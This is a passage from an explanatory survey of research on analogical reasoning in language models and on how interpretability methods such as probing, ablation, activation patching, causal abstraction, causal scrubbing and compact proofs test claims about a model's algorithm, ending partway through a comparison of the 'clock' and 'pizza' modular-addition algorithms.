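### Was counting the obstacle?

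Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. Solving these puzzles requires counting to find letters' positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time counted badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it usually used code to look up the letters' positions. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 196 people, whereas GPT-4 without code did much worse.

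Judging by their tables of errors, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 puzzles with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two. Nine of its 30 errors on the two-step puzzles were on those that required adding a letter to the end. In those cases, GPT-4 assumed the step was one instead of using code to measure it. GPT-4 did about equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it probably hadn't memorised the published puzzles.

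Almost half of the model's errors (23 of 50) followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Suppose x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, which turns h r q a j into j r q a h. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. A solver who gives this answer has correctly applied a relation that fits the example, but not the one the researchers intended.

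The reply shows that GPT-4 could solve many of these puzzles with the right tools. It doesn't show that counting was the only obstacle, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their access to code. The version without code was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length first, so some of the improvement may come from the reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the altered alphabets. Difficulty with counting also doesn't obviously explain why moving the blank in a number grid matters.

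### Children and unfamiliar alphabets

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, compared four language models with adults and with children aged seven to nine. Everyone solved five short puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then the same kinds of puzzle in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of symbols. The percentages of right answers were:

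| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The models sometimes made a kind of error that people didn't. If d e becomes d f f, most people would say that g h becomes g i i. A literal solver would copy the new letters and answer g f f. Literal answers made up 5% to 21% of responses, depending on the model, and none of the children's or adults' responses.

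To find out why the models struggled, Stevenson and colleagues asked them directly which item came one or two places before or after another. The results support the counting explanation for some models but not others. Llama did well with Latin and Greek letters but badly with symbols, much as it did on the analogies. Claude 3.5 did about equally well with all three lists, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. It could apparently find the next symbol when asked directly, but often failed to do so as part of an analogy. In every alphabet, all four models could apply rules about repeating a character, which don't depend on the order of the list.

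The comparison with children disadvantages the models more than it appears to, because the models' answers were limited to ten tokens. That was too short to write out the steps or run code, whereas the children could think for as long as they liked before answering.

All these letter-string tests used models from late 2022 to 2024, so the scores are poor evidence of what models can do in late 2026. In the picture-matching task described below, which also offers a choice between a relational match and a more superficial one, the strongest models of early 2026 chose the relational match every time.

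### Llama has no common "next"

Letter-string scores alone can't show whether a model lacks an abstract idea of "next" or has one but fails to use it. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, the first version of the work on concept vectors, looked for such an idea in Llama 3.1 70B. In some prompts, the answer was the next item in a familiar list, such as the day after Monday or the number after seven. In others, it was the first word or letter after an asterisk in a row of words or letters mixed with dots.

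The researchers scored every attention head using the same method they had used to find concept vectors, this time measuring how well its outputs separated "next" from "previous" across all these tasks. The best score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations between words, such as opposites. Even so, the model got 98% of the familiar lists right and 62% of the rows with an asterisk.

They then gave it letter strings in the ordinary alphabet and in altered ones:

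| Alphabet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35% |
| 2 letters moved | 10% |
| 5 letters moved | 5% |
| 10 or 20 letters moved | 0% |
| Symbols | 15% |

The vectors for letter strings were unlike those for the other two tasks. If the model used a single representation for all ordered lists, the vectors for the ordinary alphabet should have been the most similar to those for days and months, and the similarity should have decreased the more the alphabet was shuffled. The researchers found no such trend.

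This would explain why models do so poorly on unfamiliar alphabets. A model that has learned the order of each familiar list separately has no method for handling a new order. The result is also evidence against the claim that language models have a general notion of "successor", though Webb and colleagues made that claim about GPT-3 and this result comes from Llama.

But the missing representation can't be the whole explanation, because the model did almost perfectly on familiar lists without a common "next". The 35% on the ordinary alphabet is also suspiciously low. Yang and colleagues found the same model almost perfect on puzzles of this kind, so the prompt must matter a great deal. Each percentage in the table seems to rest on only about 20 prompts.

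The comparison may be unfair. A model has to recall a stored order to name the day after Monday, but it has to read positions in the prompt to find the first word after an asterisk. These tasks may require quite different computations, even though people use the word "next" for both. The researchers acknowledge two further problems: their method detects only linear representations, and only the letter-string prompts contain the whole alphabet. The lack of a common "next" also doesn't mean that a model solves each puzzle by entirely separate means, since Wessel found that Gemma's top symbolic induction head was the same for letter strings and identity rules.

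The researchers found a different kind of failure with opposites, categories and translations. The model got 132 of 300 open-ended prompts wrong, but its concept vectors often still represented the right relation. In those cases, the error must have come from a later step, such as choosing the word. Some of these errors may not have been real, because many words have several reasonable opposites or translations and the researchers accepted only one.

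### Matching objects or matching relations

Several of the researchers who trained the small transformer on counterparts later studied models that accept pictures. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (October 2026), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues used a match-to-sample task that psychologists had developed for children and apes. The model receives two sample pictures, both labelled with a made-up word such as "XXX", and has to choose which of two other pictures is also an XXX.

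Each picture shows a row of three shapes. Suppose both samples follow the pattern small, large, small, one with circles and the other with triangles. One option shows squares in the same pattern, and the other reuses circles and triangles from the samples but breaks the pattern. The patterns are identity rules like those given to Llama as words, but they apply to colour and size. Colour and size each have five possible patterns (AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC), which gives 25 possible relations.

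Neither option is wrong, since nobody has told the model what "XXX" means. The researchers measured how often a model chose the relation over the objects. They showed each of 729 trials twice with the options swapped, so a model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50%. Each model answered once directly and once after a prompt to think step by step:

| Model | Chose the relation, direct answer | Chose the relation, step by step |
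|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 26% | 84% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3-8B | 29% | 52% |
| InternVL3-14B | 54% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77% | 75% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 can find the relation, because they usually choose the answer that matches it when they write out their reasoning first. When they answer directly, they more often match the objects. Minegishi and colleagues compare this to child development, as young children also tend to match objects, and match relations more as they get older.

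Larger models within a family generally chose the relation more often. Middling models also chose it more often when each picture contained more shapes. InternVL3-14B, for example, chose the relation 10% of the time with two shapes per picture and 83% with twenty. Small random variations in colour and size made models choose the relation less often, even when every shape stayed in its original category.

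A model could choose the relational option without using colour or size, because the samples and the relational option each use one type of shape, while the other option mixes types. The researchers removed this clue and retested six models, and no score changed by more than two percentage points. However, five of the six had already scored at or near 100%, so the check provides little evidence about the models that split their answers between the two options.

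The perfect scores also depend on the relation. In another version, the samples share only the number of shapes. For example, after seeing three red squares and three blue triangles, the model must choose between three green circles and five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose by number 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93% and GPT-5.4 82.5%.

### An early stage for objects and a late one for relations

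To see how the choice develops, Minegishi and colleagues took the residual stream vector at the end of each of the four pictures and measured how similar the vectors were to one another at every layer. They compared these similarities with two tables, one in which the samples resemble only the relational option and one in which they resemble only the option with the same objects.

In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, the early layers fitted the object table and the later layers fitted the relation table. The change came about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% through the 9B model. The researchers describe this as an early object circuit and a late relational circuit competing to determine the answer. They use "circuit" loosely to mean layers and heads that group the pictures in a certain way and measurably affect the choice. They haven't traced how these components connect, so "stage" might be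 a better word.

The two scores are also not independent. The tables cover six pairs of pictures and disagree about four of them, which gives them a correlation of −0.5, so when a model's vectors fit one table better, they tend to fit the other worse.

The smallest Qwen model doesn't fit the idea of competition very well. Its vectors followed the object table at every layer, so the model should have chosen the object option nearly every time, but it chose each option half the time. It may have been unable to turn either kind of similarity into an answer.

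The researchers used activation patching to test which heads causally affect the model's choice. They ran Gemma-4 26B with the relational option as picture A, then replaced one head's output with its output from a run where the relational option was picture B. Patching most heads made almost no difference. Patching one head in layer 28 of 30 shifted the model towards the object option by about one logit, so that head normally supports the relational option. Patching a head in layer 12 had the opposite effect. In five more models from three families, the strongest relational head was always in the second half of the network.

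They then switched off the strongest relational heads in Gemma-4 26B, using 60 judgements per condition:

| Heads switched off | Chose the relation, direct answer | Chose the relation, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest | 87% | 100% |
| Strongest three | 50% | 100% |

The model clearly needs these heads to answer directly, but it's less clear that they represent the relation. The two patching runs differ in both the correct letter and the position of the relational picture. Patching a head that only encodes the answer letter would therefore have the same effect as patching one that identifies the matching relation, and a head so close to the output could well encode only the letter. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their word experiments by using prompts with different rules but the same correct answer.

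The drop to 50% supports the same conclusion. If two circuits were competing, switching off the relational one should leave the object circuit to determine the answer, and the model should choose the relation much less than half the time. A score of 50% suggests that the model lost its ability to choose between the pictures, as we would expect if the heads carried the letter of the answer.

Step-by-step answers don't depend on these heads. Even with the strongest three switched off, the model chose the relation every time after writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning therefore helps in some other way, which the researchers don't explain, so their account of competing circuits covers only direct answers.

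### Do the same heads matter for other puzzles?

Minegishi and colleagues also tested the relational heads on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees several pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In both Gemma-4 26B (66 puzzles) and Gemma-4 31B (80 puzzles), switching off the top three relational heads lowered the share of correctly coloured cells more than switching off three random heads did. They scored cells rather than whole grids because the smaller model got only about 23% of whole grids right even with every head working.

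They conclude that the model uses its relational circuit beyond the match-to-sample task. But the random heads are a weak comparison, because the relational heads were chosen for their unusually large effect on the model's output, and most heads have hardly any. Switching off influential heads might harm almost any task. A better test would include a task without relations, such as copying out the colours of a grid. If the heads mattered much more for the puzzles than for copying, that would be good evidence that they help with relations in general.

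### What can be decoded and what the model answers

When a model gives a poor answer, a probe can test whether its vectors contained the information for a better one. In their April 2026 study, McGovern and colleagues compared models' answers with probe results. Besides the stories described earlier, they used 80 Latin sermons by Augustine in which an expert had marked parallel phrases, such as "satiety might thirst, strength might be weakened". Given one phrase, a model had to rank others by how closely they paralleled it. The score, mean average precision, is 1 when all the true parallels come first.

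| Task | Llama, probed | Llama, asked | GPT-5.2, asked | Claude Opus 4.5, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel phrases | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Parallel stories | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The researchers interpret the first row as a gap between what Llama represents and what it can do when prompted, but the probes may have succeeded by detecting which phrases were neighbours. In that case, Llama's vectors needn't contain much about parallel structure. Parallel phrases are usually close together in a sermon, and a method that ignored the words and ranked phrases only by their distance from the first one scored 0.98, better than the probes. The vectors came from a run over the whole sermon, so they could easily contain information about position. When the researchers prompted the models, they shuffled the phrases to remove this clue.

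The stories were separate texts, so distance couldn't help, and the gap disappeared. The probes gave no sign that Llama's vectors held anything better than its chance-level answers. Llama therefore seems to have failed to work out the relation in the stories at all, unlike GPT-5.4-mini, which failed when it answered directly but could find the relation if it reasoned first.

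## What evidence would show that a model runs a particular algorithm?

Two experiments gave clear results, but each result fits more than one account of what the model computes. The heads that steer Gemma-4 between two pictures may carry the matching relation or only the letter of the answer, and a probe that picks out Augustine's parallel phrases may detect their structure or only how close together they are. Saying that a model runs a particular algorithm is an even bigger claim, because an algorithm specifies every intermediate value and how each one leads to the next.

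Evidence that a model runs a particular algorithm ranges from a good score on held-out cases to a mathematical proof about the network's weights. Each kind rules out certain mistakes but can still mislead. The order from weak to strong is only rough, since a study can have a strong kind of evidence but lack a weaker one.

### Accuracy on held-out cases

A model that gets held-out cases right has done more than store its training answers. But it could be using any procedure that works on those cases, not necessarily the one the researchers have in mind.

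For example, the AI researcher Stephen Casper set his colleagues a puzzle. He thought people who study the internals of networks too often picked problems that suited their methods, so he picked one for them. He trained a one-layer transformer to read two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1, and asked others to work out the function that had generated the labels. Plotted on a grid with one number on each axis, the 12,769 labels form a black-and-white picture with curved edges and irregularly spaced bars. The network labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly, and about 97% of those held out of training.

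Two researchers found that the network had memorized the shapes in this picture rather than learning the function behind them. Roughly speaking, it stores four scores for each number, two for when the number comes first in a pair and two for when it comes second. It adds the two numbers' scores to get two totals, and outputs 1 if both totals pass a threshold. Each number occurs in many training pairs, so the network can apply its scores to pairs it has never seen. About 450 stored scores can therefore reproduce most of a picture with 12,769 points.

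This description matches 91.5% of the network's outputs and 97.9% of the outputs of a simplified version with attention weights fixed at their averages. The two researchers argue that nobody could read the original function from the weights, because the network never learned it. Casper accepted the puzzle as solved but noted that the function remained unknown.

Held-out cases are more useful when a rival procedure would get them wrong. Li and Webb designed such cases by swapping words between the A and B roles, and much longer inputs can serve the same purpose.

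### Decodable intermediate values

An algorithm computes intermediate values on the way to its answer. If a model runs the algorithm, its vectors should contain those values at the positions and layers where the algorithm needs them.

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, looked for such values in a small transformer whose task is close to an analogy. In one prompt, A means red, B means blue and D means pink. The prompt also shows a made-up function, S, at work:

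B S D = pink blue pink

The model then has to work out the output for A S B. In the example, the output is the colour of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again. The same pattern turns A S B into "blue red blue".

Tang and colleagues describe the model's procedure in three steps, which they call unbind, rebind and produce. The model first labels each colour in the example's output with the place of its symbol, so "pink blue pink" becomes 3, 1, 3. Next it labels each new symbol's colour with that symbol's place in the question, so red gets 1 and blue gets 3. Finally it outputs the colour that matches each label in 3, 1, 3. After training on 10,000 problems, the model solved 94% of 2,000 held-out problems. Some of the individual definitions in a test problem could have appeared in training, but the whole combination never did.

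The intermediate values here are the places. When Tang and colleagues plotted the outputs of the heads that should carry them, the vectors clustered by place. They also trained linear probes at every position to detect which function a prompt had defined, but the probes did no better than chance. So the model doesn't seem to store a vector for each function, at least not one that a linear probe can find. This result counts against a rival account in which the model solves the task with something like a function vector.

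A positive probing result rules out less, because the model may never use what the probe detects. *Much Easier Said than Done* (Hayne, 2022) ablated groups of units in four image-recognition networks and found that the units probes picked out were only weakly related to those whose removal harmed performance.

### Necessity under ablation and sufficiency under patching

If ablating a component lowers accuracy, the component affects the model's answers. Tang and colleagues ablated the heads thought to supply the places, and the clusters disappeared from the vectors of later heads. This shows that one step of the procedure depends on another, which the plots alone couldn't establish.

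Removing any single head hardly changed the model's accuracy, because several heads share each step. A researcher who removed heads one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Ablation can also make a component that supports many tasks look specific to one.

Patching deals with that second problem because it tests for a particular new answer instead of a general decline in performance. For the question A S B, Tang and colleagues swapped the place labels of A and B and left the sequence 3, 1, 3 unchanged. If the output head selects colours by place, the swap should make it attend to blue where it had attended to red. The head's attention shifted this way, and randomly shuffled labels had no such effect.

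The swap changed the final answers much less reliably. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, so the model still gave the original answer in most cases. Tang and colleagues attribute this to other heads that perform the same function in a different way. The experiment shows that the labels affect the answer as the procedure requires, but that the published circuit carries only part of the signal.

Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. A patched signal can be enough to produce the expected output because it already contains the answer, or because it is abnormally strong, as Wessel's function vector was.

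### Interventions on every claimed variable

Patching one signal tests one step of a procedure. The theory of causal abstraction says what it would mean for the whole procedure to be right. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate it with a program that is itself a tiny analogy task. The program takes four shapes, in two pairs, and decides whether both pairs show the same relation:

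```
Y1 = (X1 == X2)
Y2 = (X3 == X4)
Z  = (Y1 == Y2)
```

The answer Z is true if both pairs match or if neither does. To claim that a network runs this program, a researcher needs an alignment, which assigns a separate part of the network to each variable. The alignment also specifies which activity in that part counts as true and which as false. In the network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, four units in the first hidden layer represent Y1 and four others represent Y2.

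The test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the program on a base input, but replaces one variable with the value it has for a different input, the source:

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Y1 | Y2 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | triangle, triangle | triangle, square | true | false | false |
| Source | square, triangle | triangle, triangle | false | true | false |
| Base with Y1 from the source | triangle, triangle | triangle, square | false | false | **true** |

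The researcher then does the same to the network by activation patching, copying the activity of the four units for Y1 from the source run into the base run. The network should now answer "true", although it answers "false" to both inputs without the patch. Units that stored only the final answer would not produce this change, since that answer is "false" in both runs.

The program is a causal abstraction of the network, under a given alignment, if every intervention of this kind has the same effect on both, including interventions that replace both Y1 and Y2, using values from two different sources. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable and 531,441 for both variables together. The hand-built network passes all of these tests, as its designers intended. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies the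 same definition to language models.

Trained networks rarely match a program perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the program and the network agree. This number needs a baseline. Suppose a researcher picks units that have nothing to do with Y1, so that swapping them never changes the network's answer. Two shapes drawn at random match one time in three, so the base and the source have the same value of Y1 in

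(1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9

of all cases. In those cases the program's answer doesn't change either, and the irrelevant units score 56%. Testing only the swaps that should change the answer would bring their score down to zero.

Finding the alignment is also difficult. Stanford's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a researcher who tests the wrong alignment may miss a structure that is there. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shapes task, they could not tell from its weights whether it ran the program. They found a match by learning a rotation of the hidden vectors that made separate coordinates correspond to separate variables. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits later work with making this method practical for large language models. Learning the alignment makes a match easier to find, but it also raises the question of whether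 a different program would have matched.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test a whole hypothesis at once, covering both which components matter and what each one represents. Suppose component A represents whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Then A's output for (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its output for (8, 0, 4), since both inputs start with a number above 3. Causal scrubbing replaces A's output with its output for a random input that matches the original in this respect. It does the same for every other component that supposedly matters, working back from the answer to the input. Components that supposedly don't matter are given values from arbitrary inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

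On this test, the standard account of an induction head, described earlier, recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance on text where such copying should help. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by revising the account so that the head could match three tokens in a row and use several further routes. For a model that checks whether brackets balance, the hypothesis named three heads that inform the answer. It recovered 88% of the model's performance when it also specified what two of those heads depend on, 84% when it specified this only for the third head, and 72% when it specified this for all three.

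As the bracket example suggests, a vague hypothesis tends to score better than a detailed one, because it permits fewer replacements. The claim that every component matters in every detail permits none and would score 100%. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method, later wrote that its main contribution was negative, and that the team abandoned interpretability research partly because of the poor scores. In his view, nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy.

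A transformer trained to find paths through trees did much better. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) gave it a shuffled list of the links in a 16-node tree, with the root as the starting node and the tip of a branch as the goal. The model, which has six layers with one attention head each, output the correct path from root to goal in 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

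Brinkmann and colleagues propose that the model works backwards from the goal. The first layer copies each parent's name to the position of its child in the list. The head in the second layer then looks up the goal's parent, the head in the third looks up that node's parent, and so on. Six layers therefore allow at most five steps up the tree.

After the first layer, a probe could read both ends of a link from the child's position with a perfect score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before that layer. For the causal test, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output for another tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps. This is strong evidence because the two trees can differ in everything else.

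On longer paths, the same replacements made the model give wrong answers with high confidence, and the last two heads caused these errors. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model also traces paths up the tree from other nodes, stores these partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, and later joins them. Replacing the stored paths had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, very little at five, and a large effect beyond that, as the five-step limit implies. The last two heads also favour children of the current node that aren't dead ends, which is a reasonable fallback when the search doesn't reach far enough.

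So the model combines an algorithm with a rule of thumb, and a test restricted to short paths would have revealed only the algorithm. The analysis was also restricted, since the model learned from shuffled lists but Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that list the links in order from the tips of the tree to the root.

### Correct prediction of the model's errors

If a program makes the same mistakes as a model, that is stronger evidence that the model runs the same algorithm than if the two agree only on correct answers. Any program that solves the task will agree with a good model most of the time, because both are usually right, but a program that merely solves the task wouldn't make the model's mistakes.

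The two researchers who solved Casper's puzzle predicted that their simplified network would go wrong on pairs whose totals fall close to a threshold, where the small effects they had left out could change the answer. When they plotted the errors, they found them close to the thresholds.

The procedure that Tang and colleagues recovered relies on the function's symbol being second, so it should fail when "A S B" is written as "S A B". The model's accuracy did drop to chance on the new layout. But almost any procedure learned from one layout might fail on another, so the drop alone doesn't support this procedure over others. A sharper test would work out which wrong answer the procedure gives when it treats the first and third symbols as the arguments, and check whether the model gives that answer.

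### Replacing the network with the written program

A program that describes part of a network should be able to replace that part. The RASP programs that Huang and colleagues extracted pass this kind of test for tasks such as sorting and copying, where the programs' outputs matched the model's. Running the program in place of the network shows that the description doesn't omit a step the model needs. But the program and the network can still produce the same outputs in different ways.

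Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore also require a match inside the network. They studied a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Given clauses such as "*x*₀ or *x*₁" and "*x*₁ or not *x*₂", the model had to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Each problem had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right on 99.76% of test problems.

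Palumbo and colleagues found that the first layer works as a parser. At the second item of each clause, the attention head combines both items into a vector for the whole clause. The second layer then checks the 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments by brute force, using 34 MLP units that each respond to problems that certain assignments solve. If any of these units is strongly active, the model classifies the problem as solvable. This method would be impractical with many more variables.

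To compare this program with the network, Palumbo and colleagues built translators in both directions. One turns the network's vectors into the program's values, such as a list of clauses, and the other turns those values back into vectors. They then set out four conditions, which they call axioms:

- **Prefix equivalence:** run from the start, the program reaches the same intermediate values as the network.
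- **Component equivalence:** given the network's value before a step, the program's version of that step gives the network's next value.
- **Prefix replaceability:** the network's answer stays the same when the program takes over all the steps up to a certain point.
- **Component replaceability:** the answer stays the same when the program takes over a single step.

The conditions on whole sequences are there because small errors can build up from one step to the next. Palumbo and colleagues wrote two versions of the second step. In the simple version, a unit switches on if any assignment on its list solves the problem. The detailed version uses decision trees, because some assignments make a unit less active. The table gives error rates for the conditions on whole sequences, as upper 95% confidence limits:

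| Point reached | Intermediate values differ | Answer changes if the program takes over |
|---|---|---|
| List of clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| State of the 34 units, simple version | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| State of the 34 units, detailed version | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple version is better judged by answers alone, but it describes the units much less accurately, so an experiment that compared only outputs would have chosen the wrong version. Palumbo and colleagues make the same criticism of interchange intervention accuracy, which compares outputs without directly checking the internal values.

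The low error rates for answers are hardly evidence for enumeration. The model is right 99.76% of the time, so any correct 2-SAT solver would disagree with it on only about 0.24% of problems, and neither version of the program has a clearly lower error rate than that. The case for enumeration therefore depends on the units. The 18.2% error rate there counts even one wrong unit out of 34 as a failure, so if the units' errors were independent, each unit would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time.

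Researchers have some freedom in choosing the translators, and their choices can make a program seem to match the model better than it does. Palumbo and colleagues counted any unit above 0.5 as active, but had to set active units to 2. Otherwise, the detailed program changed the answer on 24.9% of problems. They also had to decide when two values count as the same. The parser matched perfectly on the test problems if "*a* or *b*" counts as the same as "*b* or *a*", but failed on up to 84.9% of them if the order matters. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because it doesn't affect the logic.

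The choice was harder for another model, which adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. According to an earlier analysis by Neel Nanda and colleagues, it does so with sines and cosines. One intermediate step never matched when Palumbo and colleagues rounded its values to one decimal place, but it always matched when they treated two values as equal if they led to the same later results. The second standard is much more forgiving, and it assumes part of what the comparison is supposed to test.

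### A proved bound

Every test so far uses a sample of inputs, and the model might behave differently on the rest. A compact proof covers every input by using an explanation of the model to derive a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4, and its position hardly matters. With these facts, accuracy can be bounded without running the model on every list of four numbers. For anything the explanation leaves out, the proof assumes the values that would harm accuracy most.

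The alternative is to run the model on all 16.8 million possible lists, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. The guarantees below are averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying separately, and ignore order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation more fully | 2 million | 70.2% |

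A high guarantee is therefore evidence of an algorithm only if the proof is also short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) scores an explanation on both, using the guarantee to measure its accuracy and the length of the proof to measure its simplicity. The second proof does well on both. It takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

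A low guarantee is harder to interpret. Real weights contain small irregularities that no explanation covers, and the proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way, so the guarantee can fall sharply even if they almost cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to such proofs, and it gets worse as networks gain components. Their models have only one attention head and no MLPs.

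### Where the analogy studies stand

None of the main analogy studies intervenes on every variable in its proposed procedure, replaces the model with a program or proves a bound. Yang and colleagues describe their three stages as necessary and sufficient for the task. They have shown this in one sense, because Llama fails without the heads and signals from the heads can redirect its answer. But the rest of the model was intact when they redirected it, so this doesn't show that the heads could produce the answer by themselves.

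The table is ordered roughly from weaker to stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues come last because their theory predicted when a model would fail, although they provide less evidence from interventions than several studies above them.

| Study and its claim | Strongest evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Saeedi and Härmä: a head finds the matching place in an earlier example | Accuracy on held-out cases | The head's attention fits the claim, but they didn't switch it off. |
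| Minegishi and colleagues: a small transformer adds f to the source | Decodable values | The embeddings have the right geometry, but the researchers altered the training data, not the vectors. |
| Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues: late heads favour the relational picture | Necessity | The choice falls to 50% without three heads, which may carry only the answer's letter. |
| Lee and colleagues: the relation passes from B to the word "as" | Sufficiency, in part | Copying B's vector repairs some errors, but they report no control with a different relation. |
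| Opiełka and colleagues: some vectors represent a relation across formats | Sufficiency | Adding a concept vector strengthens the predicted answer, but the claim covers one representation and not a whole procedure. |
| Li and Webb: small transformers represent abstract roles | Sufficiency | Exchanging the average ABA and ABB vectors flips the answers, but a network without attention passes the same test. |
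| Yang and colleagues: three stages complete ABA and ABB | Necessity and sufficiency | They patched and ablated the heads at each stage, but didn't test how the model marks the roles of the last two words. |
| Wessel: more examples strengthen the same three stages | Sufficiency, and some interventions on linked variables | An injected rule works without examples but largely fails without the retrieval heads, which tests the link between two stages. |
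| Xu and colleagues: shared properties align entities, so attributes transfer | Prediction of errors | The theory predicts failure when a model learns the shared property last, and a model trained that way made 0.7% of the inferences. |

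## Can two different algorithms pass the same tests?

An explanation of how a model works can pass several of these tests and still be wrong, because a different algorithm might pass them too. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in modular addition, where a network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, because 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12.

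### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network first memorised the 30% of possible pairs it was trained on, and only much later became nearly perfect on the rest, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

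The algorithm they found in the trained network, later nicknamed the clock, places every number on a circle. Choose a whole number *k*, called the frequency, and let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The embedding of the number *a* then contains the point

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*)

which lies at the angle *wa*. The network adds the angles of the two inputs by multiplying their sines and cosines:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*
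sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

It then scores each possible answer *c* by

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

When *c* is right, *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the highest possible. But with only one frequency, some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores lower at others, and only the right answer gets the top score at all five.

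A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the network's error rose a lot, but it fell by 70% when they removed everything else. They also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP units with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the error by only 3%. Few of the analogy studies have evidence this detailed.

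### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. They used 59 as the divisor and fixed the attention weights so that the network attended equally to both numbers. Such a network can't use attention to multiply one input by the other. Before the MLP, it can only average the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle:

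midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The direction of the midpoint depends on half the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 1 and 6 + 8 both give 2, but their midpoints lie in opposite directions from the centre, towards 1 and 7. The midpoints of all pairs that give 2 lie on the line through 1 and 7, so the network has to compute which line the midpoint is on. The regions nearest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

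To get from half the sum to the whole sum, the network has to double an angle. The MLP can do this with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. The score for *c* is then about

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table gives the score of the right answer, 2, for four sums on a 12-hour clock:

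| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 + 8 | 1 | 0.87 |
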